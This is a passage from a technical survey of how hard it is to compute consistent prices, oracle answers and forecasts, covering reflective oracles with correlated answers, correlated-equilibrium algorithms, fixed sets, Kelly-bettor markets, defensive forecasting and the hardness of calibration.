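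Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest an experiment for a limited subject area, in which a small collection of constant-time and linear-time traders bets and gradient descent searches for approximately stable prices. This would give up the guarantee that the search succeeds, because PPAD-hard pricing problems probably cannot be restated as gradient descent. Gradient descent might still work on the orders that these traders place in practice, which they leave as an empirical question.

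The forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders becomes one for exponential-time traders if one keeps only its prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) and has the deductive process skip ahead to the same days. An exponential-time trader needs at most about 2^(*n*ᶜ) steps on its day *n*, for some constant *c*, which is less than a polynomial in 2^(2ⁿ). A polynomial-time trader can therefore imitate it by trading only on the selected days. If the exponential-time trader exploited the selected prices, the polynomial-time trader would exploit the original market.

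The stronger inductor requires running the original market for many more days, since its fifth day is day 2³² of that market, which is more than four billion. The reverse does not hold, because a market whose prices on the selected days form an exponential-time inductor can have prices on the other days that do not even converge.

Making traders commit to their orders before they see today's prices would also remove the fixed-point search. The firm's order would then be a fixed list of numbers, and the market maker could set a price of $1 for everything the firm buys and $0 for everything it sells. No trader could exploit these prices without knowing them in advance. But the proof that a logical inductor's prices converge uses a trader that buys when today's price is low and sells when it is high. Without such traders, the price of an undecided sentence could keep jumping between $0 and $1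 forever.

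## Can a correlated or averaged solution replace the fixed point?

A logical inductor that skips the fixed-point search loses convergent prices, but a reflective oracle allows a smaller change. Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle draws each answer independently, so the agents that use it play Nash equilibria, which are hard to find. Correlated equilibria are easier to find. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a joint recommendation for all the players and tells each only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, proposed an oracle whose answers form a correlated equilibrium.

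### An oracle with correlated answers

Taylor starts with a finite list of programs that provably halt. An oracle in this version is a list of answers, one for each program, and a device draws the whole list at random from a joint distribution *D*. Each program outputs a query, which scores every possible answer, and the scores may depend on the answers to the other programs. An answer is correct under a distribution if no other answer has a higher average score.

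*D* is reflective if, for every program *M* and every answer *a* that *M* receives with positive probability, *a* is correct under *D* conditioned on *M* receiving *a*. Receiving an answer is thus evidence about the other answers, and the answer must still be the best one given that evidence.

For example, suppose two programs share a network link and can each send data slowly or fast. If both send slowly, each earns 6. If only one sends fast, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both send fast, each earns 0. Each program's query scores "slow" and "fast" by the payoff it would get. Let *D* assign probability 1/3 to each outcome except the one where both send fast.

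If a program receives "fast", the other has received "slow", so the first program earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by disobeying. If a program receives "slow", the other is equally likely to have received either answer, so the first program earns 4 on average by obeying and would earn 3.5 by disobeying. *D* is therefore reflective, and each program earns 5 on average. If the programs randomized independently, then in the only equilibrium each would send fast a third of the time and earn about 4.67 on average.

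With queries of this kind, the reflective distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria of the game. Unlike with an independent oracle, an agent can't use a single probability for what another agent will do, because the right probability depends on the answer it has received. In the example, each program sends slowly two thirds of the time, but the probability that the other program sends slowly is 1/2 for a program that received "slow" and 1 for one that received "fast". An agent that ignored its own answer and used 2/3 would value both actions at about 4.67 and have no reason to follow the answer. The answers must also stay private, because a program that received "slow" would send fast if it could see that the other had also received "slow".

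Taylor excludes queries whose scores depend on the program's own answer. Without this rule, the liar program would have no consistent answer, because conditioning on either answer makes that answer certain, and the liar's query then makes the opposite answer correct. The rule also excludes the truth-teller program, even though any probability of answering 1 would be consistent for it. Matching pennies is still allowed because each player's score depends only on the other's answer. A program can't get two independent answers to the same query, because one draw contains only one answer per program.

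A reflective distribution always exists, since the answers are allowed to be independent. Taylor applies Kakutani's theorem to distributions that draw each answer independently, and shows that in at least one of them every answer with positive probability is correct. Conditioning on a program's own answer doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers, so this distribution is reflective.

The set of reflective distributions is also convex. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two reflective distributions draws the answers, and a program receives *a*. If only one of the distributions ever gives the program this answer, that distribution must have drawn it, so *a* is correct. If both do, the distribution given that the program received *a* is a mixture of the two distributions conditioned on the same event. No other answer scores higher than *a* on average under either of them, so none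 does under the mixture.

The solutions for independent oracles need not form a convex set. Two drivers choosing a side of the road can both keep left or both keep right, but they cannot achieve a mixture of these two equilibria with independent coin tosses, which would make them collide half the time. Taylor wanted a convex set to study how the answers respond to an agent's policy. The map from the numbers in the queries to the set of reflective distributions is a Kakutani map, but no such map exists from a game's payoffs to its approximate Nash equilibria.

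Taylor also conjectured that, for a finite set of queries, a computer can find an ε-approximate reflective distribution in polynomial time, perhaps using an algorithm for correlated equilibria.

### Linear inequalities in place of a fixed point

In the network example, let *a* be the probability that both programs receive "slow", *b* that only the second receives "fast", *c* that only the first does, and *d* that both do. The first program is willing to obey "slow" if 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, and "fast" if 7*c* ≥ 6*c* + 2*d*. With the corresponding conditions for the second program, this gives

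2*b* ≥ *a*,  *c* ≥ 2*d*,  2*c* ≥ *a*,  *b* ≥ 2*d*.

The four probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All these conditions are linear, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, including the one with the highest total payoff. Here that is *a* = 1/2 and *b* = *c* = 1/4, which gives each program an expected payoff of 5.25. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy *ad* = *bc*, which means the two answers are independent. This condition is not linear, so a linear program can't include it.

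The linear program becomes too large if there are many players. With 100 players and two actions each, it has an unknown probability for each of about 10³⁰ combinations of actions. But it has only 200 conditions to ensure that the players obey, one for each player and recommended action. A linear program with few conditions has a solution with few non-zero values, so some correlated equilibrium uses at most 201 combinations, but it is difficult to find out which ones.

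Papadimitriou and Roughgarden solved this problem with an algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope". Jiang and Leyton-Brown explain and improve it in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. The algorithm searches for a plan for switching between actions that gives the players a positive total gain whatever combination the device recommends, although no such plan exists. A plan consists of a switching rate for each player and each pair of actions. For any proposed plan, the algorithm computes a mix of actions for each player that the switching leaves unchanged. If the players draw independently from these mixes, switching gains them nothing on average, so the total gain cannot be positive for every combination.

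The ellipsoid method tracks a region that contains every plan it has not yet refuted, and each refutation shrinks the region. After polynomially many steps, the region is too small to contain a solution, so the refutations together prove that no plan works. A second, much smaller linear program then combines their mixes into a correlated equilibrium. The mix that switching leaves unchanged is still a fixed point, but of a linear map, so a computer can find it by solving linear equations.

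The number of players and the number of actions per player must be at most polynomial in the length of the game's description. The algorithm also needs a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players randomize independently. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a three-player game with two actions each on which the original version can miss an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed this by turning each refuting mix into a single combination of actions, chosen one player at a time so that the expected value never falls below what the refutation needs. Their version finds an exact equilibrium that has rational probabilities and uses only polynomially many combinations.

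This proves Taylor's conjecture for explicit lists of programs. In the proof, each program is a player whose actions are the possible answers and whose payoffs are the scores. Because the scores don't depend on the program's own answer, a distribution is reflective exactly when no player gains by disobeying. If each program has few possible answers and a score table covering only a few other programs, both requirements of the algorithm hold, and it finds an exactly reflective distribution in polynomial time. If the answers must be independent, finding even an ε-reflective oracle for an explicit list is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2.

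Adding requirements to a correlated equilibrium can make it hard to compute again. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) considers constant-expectation correlated equilibria, which require a player's expected payoff to stay nearly the same across recommendations. Finding one is PPAD-hard even if each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. In the games the proof constructs, one can recover an approximate Nash equilibrium from the overall probabilities of each player's actions.

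### From correlated equilibria to fixed sets

Some agents have too many possible actions to list. Sixty yes-or-no decisions allow more than 10¹⁸ plans, and a strategy may also be a point in a cube with many dimensions. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that in such games a correlated equilibrium can be as hard to find as a fixed point.

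The argument uses the earlier game, in which Alice tries to match Bob's point and Bob tries to match *f*(*x*), the image of Alice's point *x*. Each player loses the squared distance by which they miss, so Alice's best choice in a correlated equilibrium is the average of the points Bob may have received, given her own recommendation. She follows her recommendation only if it equals that average. Similarly, Bob's point must be the average of *f*(*x*) over the points Alice may have received, given his recommendation. Each point recommended to Alice is therefore an average of values of *f* at points recommended to her.

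A fixed set is a finite, non-empty set in which every point lies in the convex hull of the images of the set's points. A fixed set with one point is a fixed point. The corners of a square are a fixed set of a quarter turn, because each corner is the image of another.

In the approximate version, a table of weights specifies how to average the images for each point, and the points may differ from these averages by up to ε on average. This error is averaged over the points in proportion to the time that a random walk with the table's weights spends at each one in the long run. If neither player in Alice and Bob's game can gain more than ε on average by disobeying, the points recommended to Alice form a fixed set with an error of at most 2√ε.

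### The several-scales argument

To prove that fixed sets are hard to find, one has to recover a fixed point from any fixed set. For a cycle, slowing the map down is enough. Let *f*_α move each point only a fraction α of the way to its image:

*f*_α(*x*) = (1 − α)*x* + α*f*(*x*).

The map *f*_α has the same fixed points as *f*. Suppose *k* points form a cycle of *f*_α, with distance scaled so that no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. Each step of the cycle has length at most α, so all the points lie within *k*α of one another. If this distance is small, continuity makes the steps nearly equal. The steps add up to zero because the cycle closes, so each must be close to zero. If *f* stretches distances by a factor of at most *L*, it moves each point of the cycle by at most (*L* + 1)*k*α. For a thousand points, *L* = 1 and α = 0.000005, this bound is 0.01.

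For fixed sets in general, no single value of α is small enough, as this example (a derivation) shows. Let *f* double every number between −1 and 1 and cut the result off at −1 and 1. Its fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The points −1/2 and 1/2 form a fixed set, because their images are −1 and 1 and both points lie between these. The slowed map also pushes them apart, however small α is, so they are a fixed set of *f*_α too, but *f* moves each of them by 1/2.

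The weights, however, depend on α. To write 1/2 as an average of the two images under *f*_α, the image of the opposite point must have a weight of α/(2 + 2α), which is about α/2 when α is small. Suppose we look for a pair of points −*y* and *y* for each of two slowed maps, one with an α a hundred times as large as the other's, and put the same weight *w* on the opposite point in both pairs. If α is well below 2*w*, averaging pulls the points together faster than the map pushes them apart, so both must be at 0. If α is far above 2*w*, the points are either at 0 or very close to −1 and 1. A pair can be far from the fixed points only if α is fairly close to 2*w*, which can't be true of both maps, so in at least one of the two pairs *f* moves each point by at most 0.01.

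Anagnostides and colleagues turn this idea into a proof for any number of points. They combine *r* copies of the map, each with a much smaller α than the one before. Each point of the combined map consists of one point from each copy, so any fixed set of the combined map uses the same weights at every scale.

They then consider a random walk among the *k* points of the set, which moves according to the weights. Uncertainty about where the walk ends, measured by entropy, grows with the length of the walk but can't exceed log *k*. So among *r* + 1 walks, each much longer than the one before, there are two successive walks whose entropies differ by at most (log *k*)/*r*. At the matching scale, all the steps of the shorter walk together cover very little distance. The end point of the longer walk is hardly more uncertain, so its possible end points also lie close together. But the longer walk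 is long enough that the average displacement near its end must be almost zero, because a steady drift would carry it out of the cube. Since *f* moves nearby points by nearly the same amount, it must hardly move these points.

The number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so allowing a billion points instead of a thousand only triples the number of copies. Anagnostides and colleagues had already proved hardness for sets of constant size in few dimensions. OpenAI's model Astra GPT-6.0 then produced the several-scales argument, which the researchers simplified and rewrote.

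### Few points and a small error

The resulting theorem states that for every constant *C* ≥ 1 there is a constant *c* > 0 such that finding a fixed set of at most *d*^*C* points with an error of at most *d*^(−*c*) is PPAD-hard, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The theorem covers any polynomial limit on the number of points, but with a looser limit it applies only to smaller errors. The same holds for correlated equilibria of games like Alice and Bob's, with *d*^*C* limiting the number of joint recommendations. An algorithm that can only evaluate the payoffs needs a number of evaluations exponential in *d*/log *d*, and this bound does not depend on any unproved assumption.

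The problem remains PPAD-hard under randomized reductions even if an algorithm describes a huge set through a program that draws points from it, as long as the number of digits in the set's size is polynomial. This is because two random draws are enough to find an approximate fixed point with probability at least 3/4.

Alice's and Bob's payoffs are nonlinear in their own choices. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to games where each player's strategies form a region with flat sides and payoffs are linear in the player's own strategy. Their hardness result requires the allowed error to be exponentially small, or polynomially small if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

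If the number of points may grow freely with the precision, a fixed set is easy to find by starting at any point, applying *f* about 1/ε times and giving all the visited points equal weight. Every point except the first is exactly the image of the one before it, and the first point contributes at most ε to the average error. A hundred evaluations therefore give an error of 0.01 in any number of dimensions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires an error so small that the list of visited points would exceed the limit.

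The scheme doesn't solve Alice and Bob's game, because a fixed set is not always enough for a correlated equilibrium. Suppose *f* rotates the three corners of a triangle among themselves. The corners are a fixed set, but no correlated equilibrium recommends exactly these points to Alice (a derivation). Bob's points would have to lie in the triangle, so their average could be a corner only if Bob always received that corner whenever Alice did. Bob would then gain by playing the next corner instead.

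### How long learning takes

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium by learning. A learner's swap regret is the most it could have gained by using a fixed rule to replace each of its choices with another. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, their joint play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) defines an ε-correlated equilibrium for two players as a distribution in which no such rule gains a player more than ε on average.

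With *N* actions, an algorithm by Blum and Mansour reduces swap regret to ε in about *N*/ε² rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This is impractical for a player choosing among 10¹⁸ plans. In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, reduced the number of rounds to log *N* raised to a power of about 1/ε. For any constant ε, this is polynomial even if the number of plans is exponential. But for 10¹⁸ plans, log₂ *N* is about 60, so an ε of 0.1 gives roughly 60¹⁰, or 6 × 10¹⁷, rounds.

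Anagnostides and colleagues study games that unfold as a tree of moves, where *d* is the number of ways the tree can end for the learner. They prove that no learner, even with unlimited computing power, can guarantee expected swap regret below ε within a number of rounds polynomial in both *d* and 1/ε. An adversary can choose a sequence of payoffs in advance that keeps the learner's expected swap regret at or above ε for a number of rounds exponential in the smaller of *d*^(1/14) and ε^(−1/6), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

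In the tree, the learner first picks a row, the environment then picks a column, and the learner finally picks plus or minus. A plan for one row is therefore a string of signs, one for each column. Two long random strings agree in about half their places, so they are almost uncorrelated, and exponentially many of them can serve as separate actions. The adversary rewards plans that resemble particular random strings, and the learner can't guess a string before the adversary has used it. A known adversary for games with a plain list of actions therefore also works in the tree.

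The bound is weak at ordinary sizes. For *d* = 1,000,000, exp(*d*^(1/14)) is only about 15 rounds, ignoring constants. The result also covers only learners who face an adversary, so a central algorithm that knows the whole game might still find an equilibrium quickly.

### Games that unfold as a tree

Anagnostides and colleagues list as their main open question the complexity of correlated equilibria in extensive-form games, which are games such as poker that are described by a tree of moves. Each recommendation in these equilibria is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) answered part of the question in the same month, in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. They showed that finding a correlated equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players, if the players remember their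 own earlier moves and observations.

The method first finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of independent strategies from which no player can gain more than an exponentially small amount by deviating. It then selects a few plans for each player and a few combinations of those plans, and solves a linear program for exact probabilities. For a tree with *N* possible endings, the resulting correlated equilibrium uses at most 1 + *N*(*N* − 1) combinations, or 9,901 for 100 endings. The method therefore still has to compute the kind of fixed point that correlation was supposed to avoid.

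Cheval and colleagues also show that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players when the number of combinations is capped at certain quadratic limits. An algorithm with a longer output might still be faster, so nobody knows whether finding some correlated equilibrium of a tree-shaped game takes more than polynomial time. Finding a good one is harder. Deciding whether any correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

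### When only the average stands still

An expected fixed point is a distribution over points for which the average displacement, *f*(*x*) − *x*, is zero. This condition is weak, as shown by the program that reads a forecast *x* and returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*². The program always returns 1 if the forecast is 0 and always returns 0 if the forecast is 1, so the displacements are +1 and −1. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between these two forecasts has an average displacement of zero. The average forecast is 1/2, and the program returns 1 half the time. Yet every forecast is completely wrong, and neither is near the accurate one, about 0.618.

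The points 0 and 1 also form a fixed set of this map, because it swaps them. But an expected fixed point need not be a fixed set. Suppose the program ignores the forecast and tosses a fair coin. The same mix of 0 and 1 has displacements of +1/2 and −1/2, so their average is again zero. But both points now map to 1/2, and no average of those images equals 0 or 1, so the points do not form a fixed set. Anagnostides and colleagues show that whenever *f* is a contraction, every exact fixed set puts all its weight on the true fixed point. A fixed set of such a map is therefore as informative as its fixed point, but an expected fixed point may not be.

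A computer can quickly find an expected fixed point to many correct digits. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of digits. The algorithm is another search "against hope", this time for a direction in which *f* moves every point forward. No such direction exists, because the point farthest in any given direction can't move farther that way without leaving the region. The algorithm uses that point to rule out each proposed direction, and a suitable mixture of the points it has used has an average displacement of almost zero.

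In a cube, the algorithm can always choose a corner as the farthest point. So if *f* is a map of forecasts, the mixture can consist entirely of forecasts of 0 and 1, whatever the programs do. Such a mixture is right on average about every program, but it may contain no forecast that anyone should act on.

### Equilibria against a limited set of deviations

Expected fixed points are still useful for computing equilibria in which players consider only certain ways of deviating from their recommended strategies. In a Φ-equilibrium, no player gains by applying any rule from a set Φ to the recommended strategies. If Φ contains every rule, the Φ-equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. If Φ contains only rules that always play the same strategy regardless of the recommendation, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is much weaker.

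Linear deviations lie in between. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) defines them as the affine maps from the strategy set to itself, which multiply a strategy by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. In *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024), Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues compute equilibria against all of these deviations in polynomial time, even if the number of plans is exponential. No efficient test can always tell whether an affine map keeps every strategy inside the set, so their algorithm tests only whether the map has a fixed point there, which is easy to check. If there is none, the algorithm can rule out the map along with others like it.

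A linear equilibrium can leave a player with a profitable nonlinear deviation, as a small example derived here shows. A player chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1 and earns *x* times a number *s* that the other players determine. The device recommends 0, 1/2 and 1 equally often, and *s* averages −1/2, 1 and −1/2 in the three cases. Obeying earns 0 on average, and so does replacing each recommendation *x* by *a* + *bx*, for any *a* and *b*. But a player who chooses 1 when told 1/2, and 0 otherwise, earns 1/3 on average.

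The quadratic rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) makes these replacements. Zhang and colleagues' method also protects players against such rules, because it covers polynomials of any fixed degree. The fixed points of these maps may be hard to find, but an expected fixed point is enough if payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, because a rule whose average displacement is zero then leaves the average payoff unchanged.

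The running time grows with the number of coefficients needed to describe a rule. A quadratic rule for strategies with 100 coordinates has about half a million coefficients. In learning, the number of rounds is also polynomial in the number of coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some polynomial dependence is unavoidable when the error is small enough.

Curved payoffs make even limited protection harder. Anagnostides and colleagues show that with general concave payoffs, protecting two players against a single rule each can be as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction when distance may be measured by any norm. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for that problem when many digits are required. But for a constant number of players, an error of ε can be reached in time polynomial in 1/ε, and if payoffs are quadratic, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute many digits.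 Alice and Bob's payoffs are quadratic, so equilibria against such limited rules are easy to compute in their game, even though short and accurate correlated equilibria are not.

### How much of Taylor's conjecture survives

None of these hardness results is about reflective oracles, so we can only infer what they imply for Taylor's conjecture. The conjecture holds, even with no error allowed, for a written-out list of programs that each have few possible answers.

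The conjecture is in doubt when the answer to a single query is a whole plan or a long list of numbers. A program with such a query corresponds to a player with exponentially many actions, and the queries can express games like Alice and Bob's on a fine grid. A polynomial-time algorithm is then unlikely if the error must shrink as the answers get longer and the distribution must be short. Given the learning methods of 2024, the conjecture may still hold at a constant error for plans in tree-shaped games.

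Correlation doesn't help if the list of programs is too long to write out. As shown earlier, a chain of short programs lets an oracle with a time limit solve any problem solvable in exponential time. By the same argument, an exactly reflective distribution must answer correctly about every program in the chain. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute these answers.

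An agent could avoid long answers by splitting its plan into many yes-or-no queries, one for each decision. The list would then be explicit again, and the distribution easy to find, provided each score depends on only a few other answers. But this would guarantee only that the agent can't gain by changing a single decision. Suppose an agent makes two decisions and earns 1 if it says yes to both and 0 otherwise. A distribution that always answers no to both queries is reflective, because changing either answer alone gains nothing. A single query about the whole plan would have to return yes for both.

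## Which forecasters and bidders avoid the fixed point, and what do they lose?

Correlated answers make consistency easier because the oracle has to meet weaker conditions. Markets and forecasters can avoid the fixed-point search in other ways, which depend on who may bet against them and what those bettors can see.

### Traders with fixed beliefs

A market's price can be computed in one step if each trader has a fixed belief about the event and bets by the Kelly criterion, choosing the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a share costs *p* and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader thinks the event has probability *q*. If *q* is above *p*, the trader spends the fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth on shares. If *q* is below *p*, they spend the fraction (*p* − *q*)/*p* on shares in the opposite outcome, which cost 1 − *p* each. *Learning Performance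 of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the orders balance when the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

For example, Ann and Ben have $50 each and bet on two events in turn. Ann gives each event a probability of 80% and Ben gives each 40%, so the first price is 60 cents. Ann spends half her wealth, $25, and Ben spends a third of his, $16.67. Each gets 41.67 shares, and the winner collects the combined $41.67. If the first event happens, Ann has $66.67 and Ben $33.33, which raises the second price to 66.7 cents. If the second event then doesn't happen, Ann ends with $40 and Ben with $60.

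Bayes' rule gives the same proportions. Suppose an observer initially thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right. Ann's beliefs gave the two results a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Ben's gave them 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The observer should now assign a 40% probability to Ann being right and 60% to Ben.

The market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the total wealth. If a million traders start with equal wealth, the bound is about 13.8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the events turn out.

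Kelly orders change with the price, but the beliefs behind them do not, so the price can be computed directly. This remains possible for some beliefs that do depend on the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who bets only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor with the belief λ*q* + (1 − λ)*p*. The price is still a weighted average of the traders' original beliefs, with weights equal to wealth times λ.

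A fixed point appears when beliefs depend on the price in an arbitrary way (this is a derivation). If trader *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the wealth and believes *bᵢ*(*p*) when the price is *p*, the price must satisfy

*p* = *w*₁*b*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*b*₂(*p*) + …

Suppose a market on *d* events has a single trader, whose beliefs are *f*(*P*) when the prices are *P*. The trader stops trading only when *P* = *f*(*P*). Since *f* can be any continuous map from the cube [0, 1]^*d* to itself, finding prices at which the trader stops means finding a Brouwer fixed point.

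A market that excludes such traders can be exploited, as another derivation shows. Suppose Ann and Ben, with their old beliefs and equal starting wealth, bet repeatedly on an event that happens exactly when its price is below 50 cents. The ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's doubles each time the event happens and falls to a third each time it doesn't. The price is below 50 cents exactly when this ratio is below 1/3. From the third round on, the price moves between 44 and 56 cents forever. A trader who ordered 0.5 − *p* shares at price *p* would never lose and would gain without limit. Because this order varies continuously with the price, a logical inductor must prevent the trader from exploiting it, and its price converges to 50 cents. Adding Kelly traders with beliefs closer to 50% would make the swings smaller.

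### Defensive forecasting

For a single event, price-dependent bets cause little trouble. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes forecasting as a game against a gambler called Skeptic. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function *S*, where *S*(*p*) is the number of shares Skeptic will buy if the forecast is *p* (negative for selling). The forecaster then announces *p* before the outcome is known. Skeptic gains 1 − *p* per share bought if the event happens and loses *p* per share if it doesn't.

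The forecaster announces a *p* where *S*(*p*) = 0 if there is one. Otherwise, it announces 1 if *S* is positive everywhere and 0 if *S* is negative everywhere. In each case, Skeptic gains nothing, whatever the outcome. A logical inductor's market maker solves the same problem when it has only one sentence to price, and bisection is enough to solve it.

The method turns a statistical test into a way of forecasting. Suppose we want to detect forecasts near 30% that are followed by rain too often or too seldom. Skeptic can add up the past errors, with more weight on days when the forecast was close to *p*:

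*S*(*p*) = *K*(*p*, *p*₁)(*y*₁ − *p*₁) + *K*(*p*, *p*₂)(*y*₂ − *p*₂) + …

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast on day *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if it rained and 0 if not, and *K* is a bell-shaped function that is largest when its two inputs are equal. If it rained more often than predicted after forecasts near 30%, *S*(0.3) tends to be positive. The forecaster looks for a *p* where the weighted errors cancel.

Vovk and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. They used ten steps of bisection per forecast, enough for a precision of about a thousandth. On the random bits, the forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which uses the frequency of ones so far. When the zeros began, the new rule's forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again when the ones began, but stayed near 50% for a while on the way up.

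The same approach can combine the forecasts of *N* experts. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a rule based on bisection whose total logarithmic loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln *N*. The rule solves the equation for *p* given above, with each expert's wealth following the Kelly market's updates. The guarantee is the same as for *N* equally rich Kelly traders, but the experts may now see the forecast and revise their advice. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, calls such experts "second-guessing" and requires their advice to vary continuously with the forecast.

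A forecaster can pass a test without any insight into the future. Perdomo and Recht consider a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. For this test, their method always predicts that the next bit will equal the previous one, and after *T* rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/*T*. Yet on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, every forecast after the first is wrong. Expected fixed points have the same weakness, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

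A suitable forecast still exists when there are several events at once. Akimichi Takemura proved this for a broad range of outcome spaces, in a lemma that appears in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. But if Skeptic orders *fᵢ*(*P*) − *Pᵢ* shares of each event, finding the forecast is PPAD-hard, by the earlier argument about pricing.

### Why calibration requires randomness or a blunter test

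A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and similarly for every other forecast. The calibration error is the average gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, weighted by the number of those days.

Dawid and Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee a small error. Suppose the weather works like the liar program, so that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. In every group of days, either the forecasts were below 50% and it rained every day, or they were at least 50% and it never rained. The error is therefore at least 50%, however long the forecaster learns.

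Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated, as long as whoever settles the outcome can't see the drawn forecast first. The randomness can be slight. The method in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) uses a fine grid of possible forecasts and randomizes only between two neighbouring values. For each grid value, the forecaster tracks how many more rainy days there were than predicted, counting only the days with that forecast. The total for 0% can't be negative, and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some total is zero or two neighbouring totals have opposite signs.

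Suppose the account is +3 at 40% and −1 at 41%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4, so the weighted average of the two accounts is zero. Rain would push one account away from zero and the other towards it, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds, the two effects on the sum of the squared accounts nearly cancel, so the errors build up slowly. The forecaster needs only bisection to find two neighbouring forecasts like these.

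Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total error over *T* rounds to the order of *T*^(2/3), so reaching an average error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. The best known exponent is 0.663 (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026, *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*). No method can get it below 0.543.

The other remedy is to change the test. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) defines smooth calibration by averaging over nearby forecasts. Suppose it rained on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. This forecaster is badly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but across both groups it rained on 90 of 300 days, or 30%. Against the liar's weather, a forecaster can alternate daily between 50.01% and 49.99%. It then rains every other day, which is correct for forecasts near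 50%.

Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can be smoothly calibrated against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. For one event, defensive forecasting does this with little computation. Perdomo and Recht weight each round's error by a function of the forecast, with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, and add up the results. Their method keeps the total at or below √(2*T*) after *T* rounds, for all such functions at once. After 20,000 rounds, the average is at most 0.01 per round.

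### Smooth calibration finds fixed points

Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster that stays smoothly calibrated against every opponent who sees its forecasts is also an algorithm for finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. Suppose the outcome is always *g*(*c*), where *c* is the forecast and *g* is a continuous map. Nearby forecasts then have nearby outcomes, so the average outcome around *c* is close to *g*(*c*). Smooth calibration therefore requires *g*(*c*) to be close to *c* for most of the forecasts, and those forecasts are approximate fixed points of *g*.

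The same effect appears in games. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) let all players choose their moves using one public, deterministic forecast that is weakly calibrated, which is essentially the same as smoothly calibrated. The long-run frequencies of play approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, and the forecasts are often close to a single equilibrium. Ordinary calibrated forecasts lead only to correlated equilibria.

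Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, turn this into a hardness theorem. They cut the set of forecasts over *d* outcomes into small simplices, as in the coloured triangle. Each forecast counts partly towards each corner of the simplex that contains it, with weights that change continuously. The precision ε is the size of the simplices, and the calibration rate is the average error over all rounds. If, for some constant *c* > 0, an algorithm achieved a rate of ε^*c* at every precision, in total time polynomial in *d* and 1/ε, then every problem in PPAD would have a randomized polynomial-time algorithm.

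The proof uses the forecaster to solve a two-player game with *d* moves per player. In each round, the forecaster predicts the pair of moves. Each player's reply is a best response averaged over small random changes in the forecast, so that it varies continuously. A pair of moves drawn from these replies becomes the outcome. After *T* rounds, the procedure picks a random round, moves to a corner of that forecast's simplex, and outputs the players' replies to it. If *d* is above 2, ε is below 1/*d*³ and *F* bounds the calibration rate over the *d*² pairs of moves, the result is a Nash equilibrium with an error of at most

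4*F* + 22*d*ε^(1/3)

with probability above 1/2. For 100 moves, ε has to be about 10⁻¹³ before the second term falls below 0.1. The theorem therefore concerns very fine precision and leaves open whether rough weak calibration is easy.

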